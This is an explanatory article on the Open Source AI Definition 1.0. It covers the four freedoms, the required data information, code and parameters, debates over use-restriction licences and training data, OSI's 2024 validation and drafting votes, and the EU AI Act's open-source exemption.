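# The four freedoms to use, study, modify and share in the Open Source AI Definition

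## What are the four freedoms, and what changes when they are applied to AI?

The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) states what an AI system must offer to be called open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a US nonprofit that has maintained the Open Source Definition for software since 1998, published version 1.0 in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and that the developer release enough material for people to do so in practice. The label matters because companies use it to advertise their models and the European Union's AI Act contains exemptions for open-source AI. Much of the argument over the OSAID concerns training data, meaning the text, images or records from which a model learns. OSI accepts a detailed description in place of some or all of the data, and critics reply that this leaves people with little practical ability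 to study or modify the system.

### Four freedoms and a precondition

OSI took the freedoms from the Free Software Definition, which belongs to an older and more openly moral movement. The programmer Richard Stallman started that movement in the 1980s with the GNU Project, an effort to build an operating system that its users would control. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* lists the freedoms and numbers them from zero, because the right to run a program joined the list after the other three and seemed too basic to come last:

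- Freedom 0: to run the program as you wish, for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study how the program works and change it.
- Freedom 2: to redistribute copies.
- Freedom 3: to distribute copies of your modified versions.

"Free" here refers to liberty, not price. A developer may charge for a copy but may not exclude businesses or any other class of user.

People need only permission to run or copy a program, but to study and change it they also need a form of it they can understand. Programmers write most software as source code, which people can read, and another program translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that the computer executes. Someone who has only the binary can run it but will struggle to work out what it does, let alone improve it. So the GNU Project makes access to source code a precondition for freedoms 1 and 3. It defines source code as the preferred form of the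 program for making changes in. Deliberately scrambled code does not count. A binary under a free licence counts only if its developer maintains the program by patching the binary and has no other source.

OSI's Open Source Definition sets almost the same standard as the GNU Project's four freedoms. Bruce Perens drafted its forerunner in 1997 as guidelines for Debian, a volunteer-built operating system, without knowing of the GNU Project's list. OSI adopted a modified version the following year. The GNU Project lists what a user may do, whereas most of OSI's ten criteria describe what a licence may and may not contain. For instance, a licence must allow redistribution and modified versions, and must not discriminate against any group of people or field of work. OSI's board votes on whether a licence meets the criteria, and developers can then choose from the approved licences.

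Criterion 2 is different because it concerns what the developer hands over. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* requires the developer to supply "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". Intermediate forms, such as the output of a translator, do not qualify. This rarely causes trouble for ordinary software, since everybody knows which files are the source. For AI, nobody had a clear answer about what the preferred form was, and the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives this as the reason for a separate definition.

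### Why a model has no obvious source code

A developer who builds a large language model goes through roughly these steps:

1. Collect data, filter out duplicates and junk, and convert the rest into tokens, the short chunks of text that the model handles as numbers.
2. Write training code, which sets the model's architecture (the layout of calculations that turn an input into an output) and the settings for the training run. The architecture contains parameters, also called weights. A large model has billions of them, and they typically start at random values.
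3. Run the training code on the data. The code feeds in a batch of examples, measures how far the model's predictions are from the actual text, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this a great many times.
4. Train the model further on smaller, chosen sets of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions.
5. Run the result with inference code, which loads the finished parameters, takes in a user's input and computes an output.

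In a conventional program, the developer writes source code, other people read that same code to understand the program, and the computer builds the binary from it. OSI uses the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, as its example, saying that humans programmed it, developers can read the code, and anyone can reliably rebuild the binary.

In a model, no single component does all of those jobs. The inference code is readable but explains very little, because the same code will run a good set of parameters or a useless one. The training code specifies how to train the model, but it produces no behaviour until it is run on data. The data shapes the behaviour, but nobody wrote most of it as instructions to a machine, and even a person who managed to read all of it could not predict how the model would answer a given question. The parameters determine the output, and developers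 change them directly when they fine-tune a model (train it further on new data). But nobody can read them as a programmer reads code, and because an automatic process produces them, they look a lot like the intermediate forms that criterion 2 excludes.

The GNU Project's exception for patched binaries does not settle what counts as the preferred form for modifying a model. Someone who only fine-tunes a downloaded model is in much the same position as a programmer who has only a binary to patch, but the company that trained the model can go back to its data and code to make a new version. OSI treated the preferred form as data information, code and parameters together, and its critics disagree mainly about whether it must also include the training data.

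### The new wording

| | Free Software Definition | OSAID |
|---|---|---|
| Use | "run the program as you wish, for any purpose" | "Use the system for any purpose and without having to ask for permission" |
| Study | "study how the program works" | "Study how the system works and inspect its components" |
| Modify | "change it so it does your computing as you wish" | "Modify the system for any purpose, including to change its output" |
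| Share | "redistribute copies"; "distribute copies of your modified versions" | "Share the system for others to use with or without modifications, for any purpose" |

Both lists have four freedoms but group them differently, though the difference matters little. The GNU Project's freedom 1 covers both study and modification, while OSI lists these separately and combines the GNU Project's two redistribution freedoms into one.

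The added phrases matter more. Studying software requires only the source code, but studying a model requires several components, and "inspect its components" gives a right to examine each one. "Including to change its output" addresses a gap that software does not have. A developer could let people rewrite the inference code freely but still stop them from changing the model's output, which depends on the parameters. The phrase about permission is only partly new, because the GNU Project's explanation of freedom 0 already rules out any duty to communicate with the developer. OSI has moved that idea into the statement of the freedom itself.

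OSI also made two changes outside the list of freedoms. It applies the freedoms to the separate elements of a system as well as to the whole, so a developer who releases only parameters as open source still has to provide the same accompanying materials. It also replaced "source code" in the precondition with the preferred form for modifying the system, and it applies this precondition to all four freedoms. Read literally, this is a little odd, because people can run a downloaded model without seeing its training code. In practice it doesn't change which systems qualify, because a system has to offer all four freedoms anyway.

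According to the Open Source Initiative's (OSI's) report on the drafting process, the wording of the freedoms came out of three workshops in the autumn of 2023. OSI held them in Raleigh and Monterey in October and in Addis Ababa in November, with help from Do Big Good, a firm it had hired to run the consultation. Participants took the words "use, study, modify, share", discussed what each should mean for AI, and drafted and edited the text. Their lines remain in version 1.0. Outsiders cannot check who chose the wording because OSI did not ask participants to make their names public, which it later called an omission in transparency. Some people also complained that in-person meetings excluded anyone who could not attend, and OSI moved the next phase almost entirely online.

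None of this seems to have harmed the four freedoms much. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) describes choosing the same four freedoms as relatively straightforward. The hard part was finding an equivalent for source code.

### What "for any purpose" rules out

Many developers publish a model's parameters under terms that restrict who may use them or what for. Llama 2, for example, is a language model that anyone can download after accepting Meta's licence. But a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. Although this affects only a handful of firms, the licence does not grant the freedom to use the model, because those firms must ask permission and the GNU Project holds that withholding a freedom from some users amounts to not granting it.

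Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) attach use restrictions to an AI artefact. The RAIL Initiative, which promotes these licences, includes surveillance and crime prediction among its examples of harmful applications. The versions called OpenRAIL otherwise let people reuse and redistribute a model fairly freely. Use restrictions are common. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) lists the Llama models, Google's Gemma models and many models from the Chinese company DeepSeek among the releases that carry them.

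One reason for such clauses is that developers lose control of their tools once they release them. The RAIL Initiative points out that the same tool can speed up cancer diagnosis or power a surveillance system. Researchers who worry about this may decide not to publish at all, so a licence that forbids the worst uses could lead to more sharing. An article in The Conversation suggests that the freedom to share AI, like free speech, should be held dearly but perhaps not absolutely.

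The fullest reply, Richard Stallman's *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, predates these licences. Stallman argues that usage conditions would achieve little and do considerable harm. States enforce licences, so a state that practises torture will ignore a clause against it, and its courts will dismiss the lawsuit. People also disagree about what is harmful. Stallman supports medical experiments on animals and some military uses, while other developers would ban both. If each developer added their own restrictions, a user would have to check hundreds of components before starting any task. Stallman also objects on principle that developers should not control how people use their programs, any more than a pen maker should control what people write.

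The point about states carries over to AI, since governments are the most likely operators of mass surveillance. It applies less to companies, which have lawyers and reputations to think about. The worry about conditions piling up concerned operating systems with hundreds of parts. Someone who builds on a single model has one list of conditions to read, though the lists could still accumulate when developers combine models. Evidence on whether the clauses prevent misuse is thin, and *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* calls for more research on the question. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, a lawyer's reading of one such licence, Mitchell (2023) wonders how far the licence's drafters wanted to express ethical concern and how far they meant to pursue offenders.

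In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation, the nonprofit that Stallman founded to support the GNU Project, called the RAIL licences nonfree and unethical. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses...* quotes the post, which was written by the Foundation's licensing and compliance manager. The post objects that RAIL binds users but doesn't require anyone to give them the complete training inputs, training settings, trained model or source code they would need for control. It adds that a ban on some uses also keeps people from using a program for the common good, and recommends copyleft licences (which require modified versions to stay free) and public support for free software.

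The complaint about missing materials describes RAIL fairly, but it does not show that use restrictions are wrong in themselves. A developer could publish everything and still ban a few uses. BigScience, a research collaboration, came close to doing this with BLOOM, a language model it released in 2022. BLOOM carries a RAIL licence, and OSI thinks it would probably qualify as open source under different terms. The foundation's case against a release like BLOOM therefore rests on Stallman's arguments about enforcement and power.

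OSI wrote in its 2025 report that limits based on user numbers or commercial use contradict both the spirit of open source and the reason lawmakers give it special treatment, which is that anyone can build on it. The OSAID does allow licences to require that modified versions carry the same terms as the original, as copyleft does.

The OSAID sets no safety requirements either. OSI argues that responsible development, including government regulation of it, is "a separate conversation", and that nothing in the definition prevents developers from following ethical principles. This argument is about where safety rules belong, and it doesn't settle how dangerous an open model might be. Developers can still decide what to build, as Stallman notes of software. The GNU Project holds that a program may reject certain inputs and still be free, because users can remove the restriction. By the same logic,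 a model that refuses dangerous requests can be open source, but its users must be free to train the refusals away.

### Pass or fail, or a matter of degree

OSI treats open source as a yes-or-no question. In a 2025 talk in Amsterdam, Stefano Maffulli, then its executive director, called open source a "binary gate threshold", according to OSI's account. Linux and BSD, two operating systems with quite different licences, both qualify. The GNU Project is just as strict. It accepts that some nonfree programs fall further short than others, but considers them all equally unethical.

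Others prefer to measure openness by degree. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, from which OSI borrowed a list of components while drafting its definition, sorts models into classes by how much their developers release. PEReN, the French government's centre of expertise on digital regulation, favours models with a high degree of openness and a licence that forbids unethical use. OSI would reject that licence regardless of what else the developer published.

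A scale is more useful to someone choosing between models, since a researcher can learn far more from a release with training code but no data information than from parameters alone. Legislators need a yes-or-no definition, because an exemption either applies or it does not. Jordan Maris, OSI's EU policy analyst, argued at the same Amsterdam event that "open source" risks becoming a marketing buzzword without a clear definition. However, a yes-or-no definition groups very different releases together. BLOOM and Llama 2 both fail because of their licences, but Llama 2 also lacks required components.

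## What must a developer release for an AI system to qualify?

A model with an acceptable licence can still fail the OSAID if its developer has not released enough. For machine-learning systems, which learn their behaviour from data, version 1.0 requires data information, code and parameters. For other kinds of AI, it states the four freedoms and the general precondition but does not list required components.

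### Data information

Data information is a description of the training data. In the text of version 1.0, the Open Source Initiative requires enough detail for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". The developer must provide:

1. A complete description of all the training data, including any that the developer cannot share. This covers where the data came from, its scope and characteristics, and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled, processed and filtered it.
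2. A list of all the publicly available training data and where to get it.
3. A list of all the training data that people can get from third parties and where to get it, even if they have to pay.

"Skilled person" is a legal term, which OSI's FAQ explains as anyone with the current knowledge, experience and competence to perform a certain duty. So a developer can leave out what any competent machine-learning engineer would know, but must include the choices specific to its model.

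"Substantially equivalent" is harder to define, and version 1.0 does not define it. Reviewers have no rule for what to compare, such as benchmark scores or behaviour on particular questions, or for how close the two systems must be. The term cannot mean identical, since OSI points out that even a model's creators struggle to repeat a training run reliably. OSI's *Explaining the concept of Data information* discusses draft 0.0.8, which allowed the skilled person to use "the same or similar data". Version 1.0 omits those words, though OSI still seems to accept substitute data. Testing a developer's description directly would mean training a second model, which is far too expensive for a volunteer if the model is large. In practice, reviewers have to read the documents and judge whether they look sufficient.

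### Code

The developer must also release the complete source code for training and running the system. This includes the code that processes and filters the data, the training code with its settings, the validation and testing code, the inference code and the architecture. It also includes supporting libraries such as the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) stressed completeness in the first release candidate, a near-final draft from the autumn of 2024. In *The Open Source AI Definition RC1 is available for comments*, OSI argues that corporations keep their training and data-processing code private because training is where the innovation is happening.

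Requiring training code is stricter than the rule for software, because the Open Source Definition does not require developers to supply a compiler, the program that produces the binary. OSI says that compilers are standardised but training code is not, so people who want to build their own version of a model need the original code. Some critics think OSI has gone too far, and *What is Open Source AI* (Maffulli, 2025) records their objection that developers have made thousands of variants of Llama without its training code.

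### Parameters, licences and terms

The parameters are the easiest element to check, because the only question is whether people can download them. A developer might also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters from partway through training, and the final state of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. Version 1.0 mentions both only as examples of what a release might include. The Open Source Initiative calls checkpoints "nice to have" in its explainer on open weights.

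Code must carry an OSI-approved licence, while data information and parameters need "OSI-approved terms". OSI chose the word "terms" because it does not know whether copyright covers parameters. A software licence works because the author owns the copyright in the code and can set conditions for copying it. Parameters are produced automatically, so perhaps nobody owns them and there is nothing to license. If somebody does own them, other people need permission to copy them.

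The Open Source Initiative (OSI) takes no position on this legal question and expects the legal system to clarify it. In the meantime, OSI says in its FAQ that developers must publish an explicit assurance that the parameters are freely available to all, and that the terms must secure all four freedoms. OSI removed a footnote about the legal question from an earlier draft because it "only created confusion", according to OSI's *The Open Source AI Definition v.1.0-RC2 is available for comments*.

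The same standard applies to the data information. The Open Source Initiative explains in a checklist accompanying the Open Source AI Definition that approved terms must conform to the Open Source Definition, so a developer could not, for instance, reserve the description of the data for academics.

Mitchell (2024), a lawyer, objects in *Open Source When We Say So* to the word "approved" in the definition because it makes openness depend partly on OSI's approval, as well as on what people receive and what they may do with it. This is a fair reading. The ten criteria for software do not mention OSI's approval, so a new licence can satisfy them before OSI has reviewed it. Under the OSAID, a developer who writes new terms for a set of parameters needs OSI to approve them, however generous they are.

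### Why open weights are not enough

The definition also applies to a system's separate elements, so "Open Source weights" must come with the data information and code used to derive the parameters. A company that publishes only a model's parameters under Apache 2.0, an OSI-approved licence, has released open weights but not Open Source weights.

OSI accepts that open weights are more transparent than a fully closed model and that people can fine-tune and deploy them. It objects that outsiders cannot retrace the training to find the source of a bias or vulnerability. OSI slightly overstates the contrast with Open Source AI by blaming missing checkpoints as well as missing training code, because a release can also meet the OSAID without checkpoints.

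### A hospital with four kinds of data

In its FAQ, OSI sorts training data into open, public, obtainable and unshareable, according to what the law allows people to do with it. A hospital building a model to answer doctors' questions might train it on an openly licensed corpus of medical text (open), pages crawled from the web (public), a paid archive of journal articles (obtainable) and its own patient records (unshareable).

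- The medical corpus is open data, which people can copy, modify and reshare. Version 1.0 requires the hospital to describe the corpus and, if it is publicly available, to say where to get it. According to the FAQ, the hospital must share it.
- The web pages are public data, which people can inspect for as long as the pages stay online. The hospital must list them and say where to find them, but it does not have to republish them. Pages change and disappear, so the list will become less useful over time. OSI hopes that communities will develop standards and tools to deal with this, and it relies on the description as a fallback.
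- The journal archive is obtainable data. The hospital must identify it and say where to buy access, and anyone who wants the articles then pays for them. OSI compares this to a component that people have to buy for an open hardware design. Version 1.0 sets no limit on the price.
- The patient records are unshareable. The hospital must describe them in detail, which might mean explaining which departments and years they cover, what each record contains, how staff labelled the diagnoses and how the hospital removed names. OSI wants another hospital to be able to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

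The hospital would also have to publish the parameters and all of its code, including any code it wrote to clean the patient records. An outsider with enough money could then reassemble much of the text from the corpus, the web and the journals, but would have to use other patient records.

Listing sources can create legal risk. A commenter on the Open Source Initiative's forum, discussing the second release candidate, warned that anyone who publishes details of their training data in the EU or the US is volunteering to become a legal test case. The commenter worried that students and hobbyists would not realise this. The risk is greatest for the crawled pages, because copyright holders can check the list to see whether the hospital used their work.

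### Must developers share the data they can share?

The definition and the FAQ set different rules for the medical corpus. The difference is clearer if hospital staff also wrote 5,000 fictional consultations to train the model. No privacy law or publisher prevents the hospital from releasing these, but they are not publicly available or obtainable from a third party, so neither of the lists in version 1.0 covers them. The definition only requires the hospital to describe the consultations, while the FAQ requires it to release them.

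OSI has repeated the stricter rule several times. Elsewhere in the FAQ, it includes "all legally shareable data" in the preferred form for modifying a system. In his January 2025 slides, Maffulli asks for "the actual dataset, when allowed". In its 2025 report from Amsterdam, OSI asks for the complete training data or, if the data can't be distributed, detailed information that would enable people to reproduce it.

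OSI seems to have intended to put this rule in the definition. Shortly before the first release candidate, Nick, an OSI staff member, told forum members in *The OSAID requires training data to be shared* that developers must share their training data if they have the right to do so. One member pointed out that this wording was for the FAQ, which most people would treat as guidance, and asked whether the main text would also change. Nick replied that the main text was getting similar changes.

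When OSI announced that release candidate, it admitted it had failed to make clear that "if you can share the data you must". It said it had made adjustments and would look for better wording for the rule in the next draft. That draft added the word "complete" to the required description of the data. OSI's list of changes did not include a duty to share data, and version 1.0 does not contain one.

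The binding text is version 1.0, because OSI's board approved it. The minutes of the board meeting on 27 October 2024 (Open Source Initiative, 2024) reproduce the whole definition in the resolution and do not mention the FAQ. The FAQ is good evidence of what OSI wanted, but a developer who withholds shareable data can still meet the definition as written if they describe the data well enough.

That proviso could require a developer to release a dataset if it is so unusual that no description would allow a skilled person to build an equivalent system. But someone would have to judge each dataset separately, so the proviso is much weaker than a general duty to share data.

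OSI has had time to correct the mismatch, but version 1.0 was still the current text in November 2026. Maffulli's slides had proposed fixing minor issues in 2025 and major ones by the last quarter of 2026. That November, OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) reported on the first of a series of meetings about the definition's future.

### What the 2024 validation found

While drafting the definition, OSI recruited volunteers to review 13 systems whose developers described them as open, partly to check whether the planned data rule would admit the right ones. Most of the work took place in May 2024. According to the Open Source Initiative's final report, most reviewers could not finish or reach a conclusion, because they could not find the necessary documents online. Even so, OSI published these verdicts:

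| Verdict | Systems | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia (EleutherAI), OLMo (Allen Institute for AI), Amber and CrystalCoder (LLM360), T5 (Google) | Reviewers judged that the systems met the draft requirements |
| Would probably pass with new terms | BLOOM (BigScience), StarCoder2 (BigCode), Falcon (TII) | Unsuitable licences or other legal terms |
| Failed | Llama 2 (Meta), Grok (xAI), Phi-2 (Microsoft), Mixtral (Mistral) | Missing components, in some cases with unsuitable terms as well |

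The table differs from the review list of 13 systems because OSI gave no verdict on the listed systems Arctic, OpenCV and Viking, but did give one on StarCoder2, which was not on the list.

Licences explain some of the results. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) reports that StarCoder and Falcon carry use restrictions, as BLOOM does, and lists the Mistral and Phi families among those with ordinary open-source licences. Mixtral and Phi-2 therefore probably failed because of what their developers did not release.

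These verdicts are weak evidence that a system meets version 1.0. The reviewers worked from drafts 0.0.6 to 0.0.8, before OSI rewrote the data requirements. Even under the checklist for draft 0.0.9, a developer could satisfy the data part with just a data card (a short summary of a dataset), which participants in the forum discussion complained about. Some reviewers were also not independent. LLM360 certified its own models, and three of Pythia's four reviewers came from EleutherAI, its developer. OSI tried to find at least one outside reviewer for each system.

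McDuff and colleagues dispute some of the results, writing that very few models conform to the OSAID and that OLMo 2 and T5 would not. Their claim about T5 contradicts OSI's verdict. The verdicts on the OLMo family could both be right, because the volunteers reviewed an earlier model than OLMo 2. McDuff and colleagues give no reasons, so it is hard to give their objection much weight, but OSI's published summary also doesn't justify the passes component by component.

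OSI describes the results as part of a learning process and "not certifications of any kind". It reviews legal documents and does not plan to review individual AI systems, just as it does not review software projects. In its final report, OSI argues that developers would have to help with any certification because they are best able to list their components and the terms for each.

This works well enough for software, where people can usually see whether the source code is there, but an AI release is harder to judge. If a developer does not publish the dataset, reviewers using the OSI checklist are expected to judge from other documents, such as a research paper or technical report, whether its description is sufficient. OSI also warns that the checklist is not an operating manual for evaluating systems. When it launched the definition, the Open Source Initiative (2024) said that communities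 would conduct open and public evaluations. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* argues that the definition ultimately needs a compliance process for individual systems as well as licences.

### Which newer models qualify

Few prominent models seem close to qualifying. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined in August 2026 included the "data recipe" that OSI asks for. Mozilla lists the ten criteria for software alongside this finding, so its analysis may not be a full check against the OSAID. But if "data recipe" means data information, its absence alone disqualifies all 16.

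Other counts cover only licences, so they cannot show how many developers released their training code or described their data. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data have an OSI-approved licence, but cautions that this does not mean they meet the OSAID. A project that worked with OSI, *open source ai discovery*, examined about 20,000 models with "open" in their names or metadata on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. About 28% used the OSI-approved Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, and 58% had an unknown licence.

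DeepSeek R1 shows that a permissive licence is not enough for an AI system to qualify. DeepSeek dropped its use restrictions for this model and released it under the MIT licence in January 2025. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) report in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that DeepSeek published the parameters and training methods but did not disclose the training data. OSI noted in 2025 that DeepSeek was gradually releasing more training code and infrastructure. R1 therefore meets the requirement for parameters and perhaps part of the requirement for code, but it does not meet the requirement for data information.

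The strongest candidates come mostly from nonprofits and public bodies. OSI describes the Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US nonprofit, as trained entirely on open datasets. Smith and colleagues call Ai2's releases fully open source. They also point to Boltz-1, a model from a health research centre at MIT, whose developers released the training data too. A Swiss public consortium trained the language model Apertus on public supercomputers and, according to Mozilla, released the weights, data and training code.

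On these accounts, Olmo and Apertus have the main materials that the OSAID requires. To confirm that they qualify, a reviewer would also need to check that the code is complete, that the documentation covers every data source and that OSI approves the terms. Because Ai2 trains Olmo on open data, it can release the datasets themselves, so it makes little difference whether the reviewer follows the definition or the stricter FAQ.

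## Why does the definition ask for a description of the training data and not the data itself?

Before drafting the rule, OSI had decided that some existing systems must qualify. It also believed that privacy and copyright law would stop many developers from sharing their data. Requiring only a description seemed to solve both problems, but the evidence OSI gathered for this approach was weaker than its later accounts suggest.

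### The deadline and the need for real examples

In early 2023, OSI first proposed drafting the definition during 2024 and finishing in 2025, following the process used for version 3 of the GNU General Public License, a well-known copyleft licence. According to its final report, OSI's partners all worried that this would take too long, because companies were already misusing the term "Open Source AI" and EU regulators might write their own definition without consulting the community.

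The OSI board set a deadline of October 2024 and required support from the people who build, deploy and use AI and from those affected by its decisions. It also wanted examples of real systems that met the definition, which made a strict data rule unlikely. When forum members discussed the March 2024 draft in *A new draft of the Open Source AI Definition*, OSI's side replied that the board would have little interest in a "purely aspirational" definition that no meaningful system satisfied.

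### How the working groups voted

OSI's draft 0.0.5 included a table of the components of an AI system, with blanks for whether each was necessary to use, study, modify or share the system. In January and February 2024, four working groups voted on which components were necessary, each for a different system: Llama 2, BLOOM, Pythia and OpenCV, a computer-vision library.

Mer Joyce, who ran the process for Do Big Good, added up the votes across all four groups and all four freedoms, then compared each component's total with the average. A component with at least twice the average was "required". One between the average and one and a half times the average was "maybe required". *Report on working group recommendations* lists the results:

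| Tier | Components |
|---|---|
| Required | Training, validation and testing code; inference code; architecture; parameters; supporting libraries and tools |
| Likely required | Data preprocessing code |
| Maybe required | Datasets for training and testing; research paper; usage documentation |
| Likely not required | Model card; evaluation code; validation and benchmarking datasets; other data documentation |
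| Not required | Data card; evaluation data and results; model metadata; sample outputs; technical report; code for running benchmarks |

OSI drew the line below "likely required", which made training datasets optional. Joyce told the forum that the line was reasonable because the datasets received far fewer votes than preprocessing code. But OSI's final report says it drew the line "arbitrarily", to test whether a rule that didn't require datasets would admit Pythia, whose dataset faced a legal challenge in the United States, and still exclude Llama, Grok and Phi.

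The 2024 validation produced the result OSI had hoped for. It also showed that the developers who released their training and data-processing code were the ones who released their datasets, so the code requirement alone could exclude most closed systems. However, OSI had chosen the rule partly because it sorted familiar systems as expected. This is a reasonable check for obvious mistakes, but it provides little evidence about whether people can study or modify a system without its data.

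The Open Source Initiative (OSI) had also miscounted the votes. In September 2024, in the OSI forum thread *We heard you*, a member named Sam, who worked on open-source AI at the volunteer lab Kwaai, found 28 votes for training datasets where OSI had counted 20. The Llama 2 group could vote −1 as well as 0 or +1, and OSI had subtracted its negative votes from the other groups' positive ones. OSI later apologised there and explained that it had removed the −1 option after the Llama 2 group because it made voting more complicated.

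OSI's final report nevertheless claims that the corrected count gave the same results. Sam's figures narrowly support this for training datasets, which received 28 votes. His totals average 19.6 votes per component, which puts the top of the "maybe required" tier at about 29.

The more serious problem is that Joyce added the votes for all four freedoms together, which favoured components that were useful for several freedoms over those that were essential for one. Of the 28 votes for training data, 15 were for the freedom to study, six each for use and modification, and one for sharing. Majorities in the BLOOM and Pythia groups thought people needed the training data to study the system. If they were right, a definition that includes the freedom to study should require the data, even if few people need it to run or share a model.

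### How the wording changed

OSI never made datasets mandatory in the drafts that followed the vote, but it changed the required description several times.

| Draft | Name of the clause | Main wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0.6, March 2024 | Data | "Sufficiently detailed information on how the system was trained" |
| 0.0.7.1 | Data transparency | Same opening, followed by details that this "may include" |
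| 0.0.8 | Data information | Enough for a skilled person to "recreate a substantially equivalent system using the same or similar data" |
| 0.0.9, August 2024 | Data information | Same test as 0.0.8 |
| Release candidate 1 | Data Information | Enough to "build a substantially equivalent system"; must include "a detailed description" of all the data and lists of sources |
| Release candidate 2 and version 1.0 | Data Information | Same test; "the complete description" replaces "a detailed description" |

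Draft 0.0.6 confused people because OSI named "Data" as a precondition for the freedoms but listed training datasets as optional components. OSI meant that developers had to describe the data but could choose whether to release it. Forum members also asked what purpose the information had to be detailed enough to serve. OSI answered in draft 0.0.8 by setting a test based on what a skilled person could recreate using the information.

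The phrase "using the same or similar data" last appears in the Open Source Initiative (OSI)'s *Open Source AI Definition draft v 0.0.9*. In the first release candidate, OSI dropped the phrase, changed "recreate" to "build", and turned examples of useful information into things the developer "must include". In the changelog in *The Open Source AI Definition v.1.0-RC1 is available for comments*, OSI gives clarity as its only reason for rewriting the clause.

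People have nevertheless attributed the phrase to version 1.0 since the launch. ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available* (2024) quotes Ayah Bdeir, who led AI strategy at Mozilla, using the old wording to describe the new definition. Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* also presents the old wording as the rule, whereas BigDATAwire (2024) quotes the correct text. The difference matters because the old wording expressly allowed substitute data, while readers of version 1.0 have to infer this from the word "equivalent" and from the provision for data that developers cannot share.

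### When developers cannot share their data

OSI's argument is easiest to make for medicine, where patients may agree to let a hospital train a model on their records without agreeing to let the hospital publish them. Some developers never have a dataset to publish. In federated learning, for example, several hospitals can train a shared model while each keeps its records on its own computers.

Copyright law can also allow developers to train on data but not to share it. As the Open Source Initiative explains in its 2025 report, EU exceptions for text and data mining permit some training on copyrighted works but give developers no right to redistribute them. A commenter on the initiative's *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition* says that developers in Japan can generally copy public web pages to train a model but need the copyright holders' permission to distribute the resulting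 dataset widely.

OSI's main example is the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia, which was taken offline after a copyright complaint. In its explanation of data information, OSI says the Pile appears legal to share in Japan, and asks whether a model trained on it would then be open source only there. The commenter's account casts doubt on the claim about Japan, but the difficulty is real. If the definition required the data itself, a model's open source status could differ between countries or change when a court rules on the data.

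Sam, in *The Missing Third Leg*, accepts that a model should lose its open source status if its data disappears, just as a Linux distribution would if the server holding its source code went down. But anyone with a copy of the Linux source can legally put it back online, whereas people who saved a copy of a dataset can't simply do the same if a court finds that it infringes copyright.

Public-domain rules also differ between countries. OSI gives the example of Michelangelo's *David*, on which it says Italy has a state copyright. A developer elsewhere might consider photographs of the statue free to share but be unable to promise that someone in Italy can share them.

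OSI also argues in its FAQ that communities protect much Indigenous knowledge through arrangements that do not fit modern licences. It gives no example, but a community might let a university train a speech model on recordings of its elders and forbid it to share them. An open licence could not include that condition, because it would have to let anyone copy and reuse the recordings.

These are good reasons to let developers withhold some data, but not data they are free to share. They also leave open what to call a model with missing data. OSI kept a single label, though Karsten Wade, who reviewed Grok for OSI, had proposed separate labels, D+ and D−, for systems with and without the data. Shuji Sado, a long-standing advocate of open source in Japan who later endorsed version 1.0, also came to favour two tiers. He thought it unfair for developers who published complete datasets to share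 a label with those who disclosed only the minimum.

OSI also rejected a proposal to require developers to provide synthetic data (artificial records that imitate the originals) when they could not share the real data. It considered the approach expensive and untested at scale.

### Would a full-data rule leave only a tiny niche?

OSI argues in its FAQ that requiring all the data would limit open-source AI to systems that can be trained on open data, a niche it calls "tiny". During the drafting, a participant in the forum thread *Draft v.0.0.7 of the Open Source AI Definition* made a stronger claim, telling a supporter of a full-data rule that no system would pass, not even Pythia. Another participant pointed to StarCoder2, whose developers did redistribute its training dataset.

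Whether StarCoder2 disproves the claim depends on how strict the rule is. A moderate rule would require a dataset that people can download, whatever the licences on the individual works. A strict rule would require every work in the dataset to be openly licensed or in the public domain. Sam supported the moderate rule and thought the strict one would exclude too many systems.

The Common Pile is a good test of the strict version. EleutherAI and its partners released this collection of about eight terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text in June 2025. They used it to train two seven-billion-parameter language models called Comma, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of similar size, which were trained with similar amounts of computing power. So developers can build a useful language model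 under the strict version, though Comma was well behind the best models of 2025.

The moderate version would admit more systems, including the Olmo models and perhaps Apertus. In 2024 OSI warned that Dolma, the dataset behind the early Olmo models, seemed to have the same legal uncertainties as the Pile. But by 2025 OSI was calling Olmo's data open, and it cited the Common Pile as a sign that more open data was becoming available.

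The group of models that could meet a rule requiring the data itself may still be "tiny", but so is the group that meets OSI's actual rule. Mozilla found the required description of the training data in none of the 16 notable releases it examined in 2026. All five entries that passed OSI's 2024 validation were language models, and none was a medical model built on private records. The exception for unshareable data has therefore had little visible effect so far. It might matter more in medicine, where openly licensed text can't replace patient records.

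### What the EU AI Act requires

OSI wanted to influence regulation, but its definition came too late to shape the text of the AI Act. The EU completed the Act in the summer of 2024, a few months before OSI published version 1.0. Lawmakers had already written their own conditions for open-source models.

The Act normally requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. It waives these duties if the licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider publishes the parameters and information about the model's architecture and use. The waiver does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

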